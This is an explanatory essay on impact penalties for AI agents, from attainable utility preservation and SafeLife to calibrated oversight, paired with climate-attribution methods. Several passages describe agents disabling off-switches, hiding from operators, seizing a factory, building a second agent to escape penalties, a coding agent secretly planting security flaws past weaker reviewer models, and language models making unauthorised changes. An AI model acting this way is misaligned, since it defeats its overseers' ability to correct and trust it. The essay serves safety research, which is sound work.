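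Whether the AI gains by disabling its predictor depends on which predictor scores the plan. If the AI uses its present predictor to score the plan "disable the predictor, then flip the switch", the score includes every effect of the flip that the AI can foresee now, so disabling the predictor doesn't lower the penalty. If the AI instead adds up the penalties it expects its future predictor to report, disabling the predictor removes them all. Likewise, an agent avoided checking the switches only if the designers calculated its penalty from its later beliefs. Scoring plans with the present predictor therefore removes the incentives to disable the predictor and to avoid information, but only for effects that the present predictor can predict. An AI that expects to learn more during a long task would have to either keep using its original, less informed predictor or accept a new one, which would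 give it a reason to control what the new predictor learns.

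## Impact as a change in what an agent expects to achieve

A designer who measures impact as a change in the world, or in predictions of it, has to choose which variables to compare. *Reframing Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), a sequence of LessWrong posts by the AI researcher Alexander Turner, starts instead from the question of why some events seem like a big deal to us. Turner answers that an event matters to an agent when it changes how well the agent expects it can reach its goals. He calls this expectation the agent's attainable utility for a goal. Moving a hurricane from coast 4 to coast 5 is good news for people on coast 4 and bad news for people on coast 5. It has almost no impact on someone living far inland, even though the physical change is the same for everyone.

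### Comparing what each action leaves possible

Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), turns this idea into a penalty called attainable utility preservation (AUP). Designers may give an agent the wrong goal and want to correct it later, but the correction won't help if the agent has already destroyed its ability to achieve the right one. The penalty therefore discourages the agent from changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals, called auxiliary goals. Turner told the podcast AXRP (2021) that he wanted the penalty to work even if the agent knew nothing about the goal people would eventually want it to pursue.

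Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward that the agent can expect for auxiliary goal i if it takes action a in state s and then does whatever is best for that goal. A reward one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is a little below 1. With ∅ as the null action, the penalty is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises its task reward minus

λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

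The weight λ serves the same purpose as μ in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula. Dividing by the sum keeps the penalty the same if the designers multiply all the auxiliary rewards by ten.

Suppose a robot has to clear a table with a vase on it. The vase can be on the table, on a shelf or in pieces. The robot can move it between the table and the shelf, or sweep it onto the floor, which breaks it permanently. There are three auxiliary goals, one for each state of the vase, and under each goal the robot earns 1 for every step that begins with the vase in that state. If γ is 0.9, a robot that keeps the vase in the rewarded state forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. If the robot moves the vase to the shelf, it does best under the table goal by putting the vase back at the next step. It then misses one step's reward, worth 0.9, and earns 9.1.

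| Auxiliary goal | Leave the vase | Move it to the shelf | Sweep it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the table | 10 | 9.1 | 1 |
| Vase on the shelf | 8.1 | 9 | 0 |
| Vase in pieces | 8.1 | 8.1 | 9 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Penalty divided by 26.2 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.69 |

If sweeping earns a task reward of 1 and the slower move to the shelf earns 0.9, a robot without the penalty breaks the vase. With λ at 1, sweeping scores 0.31 and the move to the shelf scores 0.83, so the robot saves the vase.

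The penalty counts gains as well as losses, so sweeping also adds 0.9 to the robot's penalty for making the third goal easier to reach. Turner includes gains because people must be able to switch the agent off. If doing nothing would lead to a shutdown, an agent that hides from its operators improves its prospects for almost every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

Turner tested AUP in five small grid worlds, each with one tempting side effect. The agent could push a crate permanently into a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt that would destroy it, or block a pallet on its way to a worker. Each auxiliary goal gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world avoided all five side effects. An ordinary learning agent pushed the crate,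 bumped into the person and disabled the switch. When Turner penalised only losses, the planning agent disabled its off-switch.

Thirty random goals were the default, but five were enough to get good behaviour in the crate world. It makes sense that random goals can work here, because a crate stuck in a corner rules out a large share of the states in such a small world. In a large world, most random goals might have nothing to do with what people care about. (Turner also tried the method in SafeLife, the test environment based on Conway's Life.)

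### An agent that foresees everything

In a comment on Turner's posts, a reader pointed out that if impact is a change in expectations, some agents never have any. An agent that fully knows a deterministic world has expected every event from the beginning, including the flood that destroys its house. Turner replied that chance doesn't remove the problem, because in a random world an optimal agent's expectations still don't change on average. The argument has three premises:

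1. The impact of an event on an agent is the change in the total utility that the agent expects to get.
2. The agent's expectation is an average over its belief, which it updates by the rules of probability.
3. The agent always does what is best for its goal, and it takes this into account when it predicts the future.

Let U be the utility of the agent's entire history, hₜ everything it has observed by time t, and Vₜ = E[U | hₜ] its expectation at that time. Its average expectation after the next observation is

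E[Vₜ₊₁ | hₜ] = E[ E[U | hₜ₊₁] | hₜ ] = E[U | hₜ] = Vₜ.

The middle step holds because, as before, a prediction is the average of the possible later predictions. The expected impact is therefore zero. If the agent knows the complete state and the laws and has calculated what follows from them, it knows what it will observe next. Only one value of Vₜ₊₁ is then possible, so it equals Vₜ, and the impact of every step is exactly zero.

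U has to include rewards the agent has already received, and it has to discount all rewards, past and future, from one fixed date. Otherwise expectations appear to rise as a reward gets closer. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that is three steps away is worth 0.729 now and 0.81 after one step, even though the agent has learned nothing.

An agent in a deterministic world can still be surprised if it doesn't know everything. In the earlier example with two lamps, suppose the agent earns 1 if the left lamp is lit at tick 2. Its expectation rises from 1/2 to 5/6 if it sees the lamp lit at the start, and falls to 1/6 if it sees the lamp dark. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average change is zero, but the average size of the change is 1/3. If designers penalised this size, the agent would again have a reason not to look.

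The argument also makes it hard to say when an agent gains power. If an AI was always going to be able to take over a factory, it had that power from the start, and the takeover only makes other people realise it. Turner and the reader both came to doubt that "don't gain power" has a neat mathematical definition, and suspected that people use a rough rule of thumb to judge when someone has gained power. The reader suggested studying worlds with several agents, where no agent can model the whole world, so none can have perfect expectations.

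### Comparing actions instead of moments

The AUP formula penalizes even a robot that foresees everything, because the formula compares two actions at the same moment. A robot that always knew it would sweep the vase away still gets a penalty of 18, because it would have had different prospects if it had left the vase alone. The auxiliary goals also break the third premise of the zero-impact proof, which covers only the goal that an agent is pursuing. A robot that breaks a vase for the sake of its task isn't doing what is best for the goal of keeping the vase on the table, so its attainable utility for that goal can fall even if it foresaw the breakage.

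Each Q-value is an average over possible outcomes, and the formula averages before it subtracts. AUP therefore ignores unforeseeable effects in the same way as the belief difference, provided the designers calculate the Q-values from the agent's beliefs. Suppose ten auxiliary goals each earn 1 if one of the ten coasts escapes the hurricane, and the agent has one chance to move the storm to the next coast. If it has no idea where the storm is heading, every goal is worth 0.9 whether it acts or not, so the penalty is zero. If it knows the storm is heading for coast 4, moving it raises one goal's value by 1 and lowers another's by 1, so the penalty is 2, or 0.22 after scaling. Turner's definition assumes the agent knows the state, so it gives the second result.

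Comparing an action with doing nothing can make the penalty too small when the action gives the agent power, because the formula assumes that after the null action the agent does whatever is best for the auxiliary goal. Suppose an AI can take over a factory in one step, and an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step that begins with the AI in control. Taking over now is worth 9, while doing nothing now and taking over at the next step is worth 8.1. The penalty for seizing the factory is therefore 0.9, half the penalty for moving a vase to a shelf.

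In Turner's off-switch example of this weakness, an agent that disables the switch now may get only a small penalty, because it could otherwise have disabled it at the next step. He addresses this by simulating what happens if the agent acts and then stays idle for several steps, and comparing that with staying idle throughout. In the grid world, someone has shut the idle agent down by then, so the difference is large. But this works only if the opportunity expires. If the AI can still take over the factory after nine idle steps, its prospects at that point are worth 9, compared with 10 if it already has the factory, so the penalty remains small.

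An agent can also get around the formula by building a second agent. AUP measures what the first agent can achieve, so it may not count the power of a second agent that the first doesn't control. Naiff and Goel report that this loophole affects penalties for gaining abilities but not penalties for losing them. An agent that breaks the vase still loses the ability to put it back on the table, even if it has built a second agent.

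### Measuring against weaker beliefs

To make the takeover count, designers can calculate attainable utility from beliefs weaker than the agent's own. If those beliefs don't include the possibility of seizing the factory, the predicted value of doing nothing is 0 instead of 8.1. The predicted value of seizing the factory is still 9, because who controls the factory afterwards is clear even under the weaker beliefs, so the penalty rises from 0.9 to 9.

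The reader who raised the zero-impact puzzle objected that this approach fails to use the AI's understanding of the world. The fixed predictor that lacked the switch positions had the same weakness. For example, the AI might find an obscure change to the factory's ordering system that will give it control of the factory in a month. If the weaker beliefs don't include that connection, the penalty is zero.

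The objection is strong because people most need the penalty for plans that neither they nor weaker systems would think of. But using the AI's full knowledge brings back the small penalty of 0.9. Weaker beliefs work best for gains in power that are easy to recognise after they happen, even if nobody predicted them.

### Beliefs about hidden states

Turner's definition of AUP requires the agent to know its state. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends AUP to hidden states as part of a design for corrigible AI, which is AI that accepts correction and shutdown. The AI adds up five weighted scores. From the highest weight to the lowest, they reward it for deferring to a human, keeping its off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task.

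In the simplest version, there is a single round. The assistant sees part of the state and then acts immediately, waits for a human to approve or refuse, or shuts itself down. Let b be its belief about the state after this observation, and b′ its belief about the next state, given its action and any reply from the human. With k auxiliary scores uᵢ, each rating a state from 0 to 1, the impact penalty is

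(1/k) Σ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|.

One of these scores might be 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it doesn't. Although this penalty compares two moments, the zero-impact proof doesn't apply to it, because each uᵢ depends only on the state at one moment, not on the agent's entire history. Unlike Turner's Q-values, the scores don't have to measure what the agent could achieve.

Nayebi defines the null action as one that leaves the state unchanged, so the baseline is the agent's current belief. In a world that changes by itself, this brings back the problem with using the starting state as a baseline. In the example with two lamps, an agent that sees the left lamp lit believes it has a 1/2 probability of being lit at the next tick. If one of the scores is 1 when the lamp is lit, that score changes by 0.5 even though the agent has done nothing.

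The main theorem gives conditions on the weights α₁ to α₅ under which an assistant that maximises the total always waits for approval, never lies and has an impact penalty of zero. Let B be the largest possible size of the task score and c the smallest impact penalty above zero. The conditions are α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅, α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅ and α₄ > 2Bα₅/c. If B is 1 and c is 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet them.

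The last part of this result is weaker than it sounds, because the proof assumes that the assistant can always find a truthful message that brings its impact penalty to zero. But if the human approves a task that changes one of the auxiliary scores, the penalty may be above zero whatever the assistant says.

A second theorem allows for errors in the learned scores and in the assistant's planning. With the weights above, if these errors add up to 0.001 in Nayebi's measure, the probability that the assistant breaks one of the three rules is at most about 1.1%.

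The extension to many rounds works only for very short-sighted agents, unless designers also limit the size of later rewards. Nayebi says that larger weights alone are enough only if γ is below one third at best. The real limit seems to be lower. The theorem requires a margin, which is at most α₄, to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights (with α₅ multiplied by B). The first four weights alone add up to more than 4α₄, so γ must be below 1/9, and an agent with such a low γ hardly values anything beyond its next step. The paper contains proofs but no experiments, so it doesn't show how well the impact penalty works in practice.

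### Setting the weight from experience

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, point out that AUP requires the best possible Q-values for every auxiliary goal, gives no principled way to choose λ, and doesn't guarantee how often the agent will do harm. They replace the Q-values with any scores that other systems, called overseers, give to the agent's options. If overseer i gives action a the score qᵢ(a), and a₀ is a safe baseline action, the agent maximises

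U(a) − λ Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|,

where U is its own rating of the action. After each action, the controller observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and changes the weight:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here α is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment. The penalty becomes stricter after harm and slightly looser after each safe action.

The guarantee assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the baseline action is always available and never harmful, and that at least one overseer scores every other action differently from the baseline. There is then some weight L above which the agent always chooses the baseline. Once λ passes L, no harm occurs and λ falls, so it can never exceed L + η if it starts below that level. Adding up all the adjustments over n actions shows that the average loss is α + (final λ − first λ)/(ηn). It follows that

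average loss ≤ α + [(L − first λ)/η + 1]/n.

For example, suppose L is 1, λ starts at 0, η is 0.1 and the target is 10%. The guaranteed limit is 21% after 100 actions and 11.1% after 1,000.

This guarantee comes from the adjustments and gives little evidence about whether the penalty measures impact. It would hold even if the overseers gave random scores, as long as those scores differed from the baseline's. Better overseers let the agent do more useful work at the same rate of harm.

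Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. A coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each problem, with different amounts of effort. The solution with the least effort was the baseline. On about half of the problems, the agent had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the most thorough solution. Ten reviewers based on a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each solution after seeing it alongside four random files from the project.

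| Rule | Problems where the chosen solution has a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rates of harm are close to the targets, but the method gives up much of the useful work. The most thorough solution was free of planted flaws on 45% of the problems. If planting a flaw doesn't affect whether a solution works, a perfect reviewer that accepted the most thorough solution only when it had no planted flaw, and otherwise chose the baseline, would solve about 20% of the problems without letting any flaws through. The weaker reviewers reached that level only by allowing flaws in 21% of cases. They did worse because the penalty depends on their weaker beliefs, and they have to guess which solutions contain a flaw,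 even though the agent knows.

In a text adventure from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which records ethical violations such as stealing and betrayal, the violation rate was 21.5% without the penalty and 10.9% with it, against a target of 10%. The average reward was 54 without the penalty and 49 with it.

Overman and Bayati also compared their method with AUP at a fixed weight. An agent crossed a grid where animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, and each step that harmed any animals counted as one violation. At nearly the same violation rate, about 22.5%, the agent with the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70 and the agent with the fixed weight earned 62. In two sample journeys of 70 steps, the agent with the adjustable weight did less harm in summer (61 compared with 88) but more in winter (55 compared with 19), so its total harm was slightly higher (116 compared with 107).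 Overman and Bayati consider the extra winter harm a good trade because the agent explored more. But the comparison also shows that controlling how often harm occurs doesn't control how much harm there is. They say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes because it controls only the long-run rate of harm.

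## How influence is measured in practice: a simulated board and the weather

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) run a Life board with and without an agent, like the reader in the 2012 thread, but to test learning agents they compare averages over many states instead of single boards. Climate scientists use a similar method to estimate how much human emissions have changed the chance of a heatwave.

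### A test on the Life board

A SafeLife agent moves around a board, adding or removing live cells next to it. On some levels it earns three points for each live cell it creates in a blue area, and on others one point for each red cell it removes. Fragile green patterns are nearby but don't affect the reward, and SafeLife tests whether the agent learns to leave them alone without anyone telling it to. Some levels also have spawners, which create live cells at random and so sustain a constantly changing yellow pattern.

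To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley need to know what the board would have become if the agent had done nothing. They point out that on a chaotic board, any uncertainty about the start leaves many very different answers possible. Random spawners have the same effect. So their baseline is a distribution of states, and the calculation has four steps:

1. When the agent finishes, at time t, let the board run on without it and record 1,000 states.
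2. Run a copy of the starting board for t ticks with no agent at all, then record 1,000 states of that.
3. For each square and each colour, work out in what share of the 1,000 states a cell of that colour occupies the square. This gives a map of average densities for each run.
4. Find the cheapest way to turn one map into the other.

The earth-mover distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest total change needed to turn one density into the other. Moving one cell's worth of density by k squares counts as tanh(k/5), which is 0.20 for one square, 0.76 for five and almost 1 for a long move. Adding or removing a cell's worth counts as 1. If an agent shifts a green 2 by 2 block one square to the right, the smallest repair moves two of its cells by two squares each, so the distance is 0.76. If the agent destroys the block, the distance is 4.

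Averaging removes differences in timing. If the agent delays a blinker by one tick, the two boards differ on four cells at every tick from then on. But in both runs the blinker's middle cell is always alive and each of the four cells around it is alive half the time, so the densities match and the distance is zero.

Averaging over many states also works for random patterns. Suppose each cell in a yellow region of 100 squares is alive 30% of the time, independently of the others. Two unrelated snapshots of the region then differ on 42 cells on average, even if the agent never went near it. The average densities are close to 0.3 in both runs, so most of this difference disappears, leaving only sampling noise. With 1,000 states, two runs without an agent still differ by about 10% of the average number of random cells. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of states, so reducing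 it to 1% would take 100,000 states.

This measure follows Armstrong's advice to subtract last, but unlike the belief difference, it compares one square at a time. It therefore misses changes in correlation, such as when two blinkers that used to flip in step now flip alternately.

The measure also averages over time within a single run, instead of over the starting states that an agent considers possible. Wainwright and Eckersley justify this by assuming the boards are roughly ergodic, so one long run passes through the typical states in the right proportions. This is reasonable for a spawner's pattern but less convincing for a board without spawners, where most patterns settle down. A stray cell may decide which blocks and blinkers remain, and the average over the next 1,000 ticks then reflects that one result. An agent that could not have predicted the result still gets the full score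 for it, so on such boards the measure works more like the same-world difference.

### A penalty that made agents more destructive

Each type of level has 100 fixed test boards of 26 by 26 cells, and each agent played every board ten times. Wainwright and Eckersley trained some agents only to earn points. Others also lost a fixed amount for every cell that differed from its starting state. This penalty is easy to calculate because it doesn't require simulating the board without the agent.

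These are the results for removing red patterns on boards with spawners. The last two columns give the side effects as a share of the largest possible:

| Penalty per changed cell | Task completed | Green patterns | Yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The score of 0.09 for yellow patterns is about the noise level, so the agents without a penalty had no detectable effect on them. With a penalty of 0.5, the score rose to 0.91. A spawner constantly creates cells that weren't there at the start, and each one counted against the agent, so the agents did better by destroying the spawners. Krakovna and colleagues' sushi robot had the same incentive to stop the world from changing. With the strongest penalty, the agents avoided both kinds of damage only because they did almost nothing.

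The effect was less clear when the agents had to build patterns near spawners. The yellow score stayed at the noise level until the penalty weight reached 1.5, when the score rose to 0.27 and the agents completed only 3% of the task. On boards without random elements, the penalty worked as intended. At a weight of 1, green damage fell from 0.35 to 0.21 for building and from 0.27 to 0.19 for removing, and the agents completed six percentage points less of each task.

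In another set of levels, the agent only had to reach an exit, past fragile green oscillators and a robust yellow pattern that soon reforms after a disturbance. A safe agent should walk through the yellow pattern. Comparing averages favors this route, whereas counting changed cells would favor going through the green, because a step into the chaotic yellow pattern may change every cell in it from then on, while breaking an oscillator changes only a few. But the agents did badly. Without a penalty, they reached the exit in 64% of attempts, with green damage of 0.62. A penalty of only 0.1 per cell cut the success rate to 6.7% without reducing the damage.

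### Attainable utility on the same boards

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation on SafeLife, after the method had succeeded in tiny grid worlds. The method still penalizes the agent for changing how well it could pursue auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. SafeLife's boards have billions of possible states, far too many for a table of random rewards, so Turner and colleagues let an agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number. Raising that number became the only auxiliary goal. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could raise the number from any position, and 3.9 million more learning the task with the penalty.

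The table compares it with an agent trained by the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green patterns nearby | 28% | higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, more green patterns nearby | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

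A third agent, penalized for departing from the starting state, damaged fewer green patterns than the attainable utility agent on two of the three tasks without spawners, but it earned less reward. On tasks with spawners, it wandered and usually earned nothing. The attainable utility agent had its largest advantage over this agent on boards that change by themselves. This makes sense because a yellow pattern that re-forms itself barely changes the agent's prospects for its auxiliary goal, whichever cells are alive at the moment.

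It is unclear how far the result generalises, because the agents were scored on the boards they had trained on, usually a set of eight. When Turner and colleagues used larger sets, side effects tended to rise but stayed below those of the agent without a penalty. One auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, which surprised them because adding goals had helped in the grid worlds. They suspect that breaking a pattern makes most goals harder to reach, so a single goal can stand in for many. They also suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn the task, which would explain how it earned extra reward.

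### From Life boards to office software

Research on side effects has since gone in several directions. In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) trained a separate "safe agent" only to avoid side effects in SafeLife. The agent doing the task lost points when its action probabilities differed from the safe agent's. A safe agent trained on one task could guide agents on other tasks without more training, and the results were competitive with subtracting a side-effect penalty directly from the reward. Turner's thesis recast avoiding side effects as a game in which the AI learns its real goal only later and has to keep its options open until then.

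*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models for side effects on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of changes the user has authorised. A program replays every change the model made, checks whether the task is done, and counts any change not on the list as damage. The models completed 89.2% of the tasks and made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

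Most of the trouble came from ambiguous requests, such as one to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice had sent two. The models had instructions to ask in such cases but acted without asking 38.8% of the time. When the request was clear, 4.1% of successful runs still included an unauthorised change. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) studies a similar failure in coding agents, which it calls "harmful success", such as when an agent does what the user asked but also deletes unrelated files.

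Scoring a model against a list of permissions avoids the problem of chaos. The records in these tasks change only when the model changes them, so nobody has to predict what would have happened otherwise. But the score ignores the consequences of each change. It counts an authorised email that starts a panic as harmless, and an unauthorised comment on a ticket as damage even if nobody reads it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* states explicitly that it measures whether the model kept to its authorisation, not harm. The method also requires someone to write the list, whereas an impact measure is supposed to work where nobody can.

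### Heatwaves with and without emissions

Nobody can run the real atmosphere twice, so climate scientists run a model many times with the greenhouse gases and other pollutants that people have emitted, and many times without them. They define an event, such as a summer above some temperature, and count how often it occurs in each set. They compare these frequencies, rather than one run's summer of 2003 with another's, because chaos soon makes the weather in any two runs unrelated.

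Let p₁ be the event's probability with emissions and p₀ its probability without them. The risk ratio is p₁/p₀, and the fraction of attributable risk is

1 − p₀/p₁.

Down To Earth's *Australia's January heatwave was 'five times more likely' due to climate change* reports a finding by World Weather Attribution, a group that studies extreme weather soon after it happens. The January 2026 heatwave's risk ratio of 5 gives a fraction of 1 − 1/5, or 80%. Of every five such heatwaves in today's climate, one would be expected without the warming and four are extra.

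The European summer of 2003 was one of the first events studied with this method. In *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) set a threshold for the average summer temperature over a large part of the continent at 1.6°C above the 1961 to 1990 average. Only 2003 had passed it in records going back to 1851. They were more than 90% confident that human influence had at least doubled the risk of a summer above that threshold. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel on climate science, gives the best estimate as a fourfold increase, or a fraction of 75%. Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* gives ranges of 2 to 10 for the ratio and 50 to 90% for the fraction.

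The study avoided saying that emissions caused the heatwave. According to a passage quoted in Inkstain's *European Heat Wave* (2004), whether they did so "in a simple deterministic sense" is "an ill-posed question", because almost any such event might have occurred by chance without the emissions.

The result depends on the model. Stott and colleagues used the HadCM3 model and assumed that emissions had raised the average summer temperature without changing how much summers vary. The IPCC notes some evidence that European summers had become slightly more variable, which could also make extreme heat more common. It adds that studying shorter, more local heatwaves would require more detailed models.

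Counting is also difficult when events are very rare. Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015) say in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* that researchers can typically do only 10 to 100 runs. A summer with a probability of 0.8% has a 45% chance of never appearing in 100 runs. Researchers therefore fit a curve to the hottest simulated summers and read the probability off its tail, so the estimate depends partly on which curve they choose.

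In June 2026 another heatwave broke national temperature records in several European countries. World Weather Attribution's *Fossil fuel emissions have rapidly worsened European heatwaves* (2026) compared the probability of such heat today with its probability in earlier climates, rather than in a world without emissions. Daytime heat like this would have been about 10 times less likely in 2003, and the night-time heat more than 100 times less likely. By the same formula, warming since 2003 accounts for about 90% of today's risk of such hot days and over 99% of the risk for nights. Temperatures like these would have been virtually impossible in June 1976, according to the study.

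The nights had a larger change in probability than the days but a smaller change in temperature. Climate Change Post's *Today's heatwave in Europe virtually impossible just 50 years ago* reports that the days would have been about 2°C cooler in 2003 and the nights about 1.3°C cooler. A risk ratio depends on how large the warming is relative to the usual variation and on how rare the event is, so it doesn't measure the amount of warming.

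Imperial College London's *Climate change increases heat health risks from 2026’s May and June heatwaves* uses climate models to make a comparison with a world without any human-caused warming. In these results, warming made such heatwaves 1.4 to 1.8°C hotter and 3 to 7 times more likely, which means that 67% to 86% of their probability is attributable to warming.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

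Hannart and colleagues, who include Judea Pearl, argue that event attribution lacked a definition of "cause", and they separate two meanings. The probability of necessary causation, PN, is the chance that the event wouldn't have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficient causation, PS, is the chance that the event would have occurred with the cause, given that neither occurred.

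In their example, someone fires a gun in an apparently deserted place and hits a person a kilometre away. PN is close to 1 because there would have been no injury without the shot, but PS is close to 0 because such a shot almost always misses. A court deciding who is to blame for the injury needs PN. Someone choosing a policy to reduce shootings needs the policy to work, so they care more about PS.

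If the cause never prevents the event, and nothing else influences both of them, then

PN = 1 − p₀/p₁ and PS = 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀).

The fraction of attributable risk is the probability of necessary causation (PN). For the summer of 2003, Hannart and colleagues choose illustrative values from the published ranges, with a heatwave probability of p₀ = 0.0008 without emissions and p₁ = 0.008 with them. PN is then 0.9 and the probability of sufficient causation (PS) is 0.0072, so emissions were very likely necessary for the heatwave but almost certainly not sufficient.

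The answer changes with the definition of the event. Suppose temperatures follow a bell curve and warming raises them by one standard deviation:

| Event | p₀ | p₁ | PN | PS | p₁ − p₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 standard deviations above the old average | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| More than half a standard deviation above it | 31% | 69% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| No more than 2 standard deviations below it | 97.7% | 99.9% | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

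The same warming is a necessary cause of an extremely hot summer and a sufficient cause of a summer that isn't unusually cold. The results also depend on the period considered. Emissions raise the probability of "at least one summer like 2003 in 200 years" from 15% to 80%, so PN and PS are both about 0.8. Hannart and colleagues point out that this calculation assumes the climate of 2003 lasted for the whole 200 years. Warming was weaker earlier on, so the true values are lower, especially for PS.

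The last column shows the belief difference for each event. For 2003 it is only 0.0072, although the heatwave became ten times more likely. An impact penalty based on total variation distance for that event alone would therefore be very small. Designers who want a penalty to reflect increases in the probability of rare disasters would have to give those disasters extra weight or measure probability ratios.

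The formula for PN assumes that emissions never prevent a heatwave. Hannart and colleagues think exceptions are physically unrealistic for many events, as long as other conditions stay the same, which they don't in a chaotic atmosphere. As with Park's butterfly and tornado, the histories with and without emissions would be unrelated in detail by 2003, so the history without emissions had only a 0.08% chance of a heatwave that summer. The probability that the heatwave wouldn't have occurred without emissions is then 99.92%, rather than the 90% the formula gives. The higher figure is consistent with the formula because, without the assumption, 1 − p₀/p₁ is only a lower bound, like the bounds Tian and Pearl published.

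But the higher number isn't evidence against emissions in particular. Take any disturbance in 1850 that was just large enough to rearrange later weather, such as a barn door slamming:

| Possible cause | 1 − p₀/p₁ | Probability that 2003 would have had no such heatwave without it |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 90% | 99.92% |
| A barn door in 1850 | 0% | 99.2% |

The fraction is the more useful number because it shows that the door didn't make any summer more likely to be hot. In a chaotic atmosphere, though, the fraction isn't exactly the probability that Hannart and colleagues say it is.

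### Holding the weather pattern fixed

Some climate scientists think this method relies too heavily on the models. Kevin Trenberth, John Fasullo and Theodore Shepherd argued in 2015 that models simulate changes in winds and pressure systems poorly, so a study of probabilities can easily miss a real effect. They proposed taking the weather pattern as given and asking how much a warmer atmosphere and ocean changed its consequences. Climate scientists call this the storyline approach.

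Two studies of the June 2026 heatwave asked different questions. World Weather Attribution asked how likely such heat was. In *Anthropogenic climate change amplified the June 2026 Western European heatwave*, Zanchi, Holmberg and colleagues (2026) searched past records for surface pressure patterns like the one that trapped the hot air, then compared matches from 1950–1987 with matches from 1988–2025 to see how much warmer the later ones were. The difference was up to 2.5°C, including up to 2.2°C in Toulouse and 1.5°C in Paris and London. LSCE's *Climate change amplified the exceptional March 2026 North America heatwave* describes the same method for a heatwave in western and central North America, and says that keeping the large-scale pattern fixed isolates the contribution of climate change.

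The objection to storylines is that warming may also change how often the pattern occurs. Friederike Otto and colleagues argued in 2016 that the overall risk depends on both. If the heatwave occurs only under one weather pattern w, its probability is

P(heatwave) = P(w) × P(heatwave given w).

Suppose that the weather pattern w occurs in 10% of Junes, and that warming raises the chance of extreme heat under it from 5% to 20%. A storyline study finds that extreme heat has become four times as likely when w occurs. If warming also makes w half as common, the overall risk only doubles, from 0.5% to 1%. If w falls to 2% of Junes, the overall risk drops to 0.4%, so warming has made such heatwaves rarer even though they are more likely whenever w occurs.

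Zanchi and colleagues found that patterns like that of June 2026 now last longer, which prolongs the heat. Comparing temperatures under a fixed pattern leaves this out, so they report it separately. Another weakness of their method is that two historical periods differ in more than their greenhouse gases. For example, the North Atlantic was in a warmer phase of a natural cycle for more of the recent matches. They think this mainly affected which patterns occurred, not the warming itself, which was large and appeared across the whole region. That is plausible, but comparing historical periods can't separate the effects of the cycle from those of greenhouse gases as cleanly as model runs that differ only in emissions.

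Without emissions, Europe would almost certainly have had different weather in June 2026, so a storyline doesn't describe what would actually have happened. The comparison is still useful, just as we can learn how much worse speeding made a crash without knowing whether a slower driver would have been on that road at that moment. The two methods don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. A planner deciding how many hospital beds a city will need wants the overall probability, while an engineer checking whether a railway can survive the next such weather pattern wants the temperature that comes with it.

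### Who makes the predictions

SafeLife and event attribution both get a stable answer out of a chaotic system by comparing averages or frequencies rather than individual histories. Both require someone to choose what to compare. SafeLife's safety score covers only the green patterns, and the study of summer 2003 covered only one region's average temperature that season. These choices are a large part of what keeps butterfly effects out of the results.

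No agent measures its own impact in either case. The SafeLife score comes from a tester who has a complete copy of the board and can rerun it without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley want to keep the score out of training, because agents would otherwise learn to satisfy the test rather than to avoid side effects. They suggest that an agent could estimate its side effects by learning to simulate its surroundings, but the agents they trained had no such simulator.

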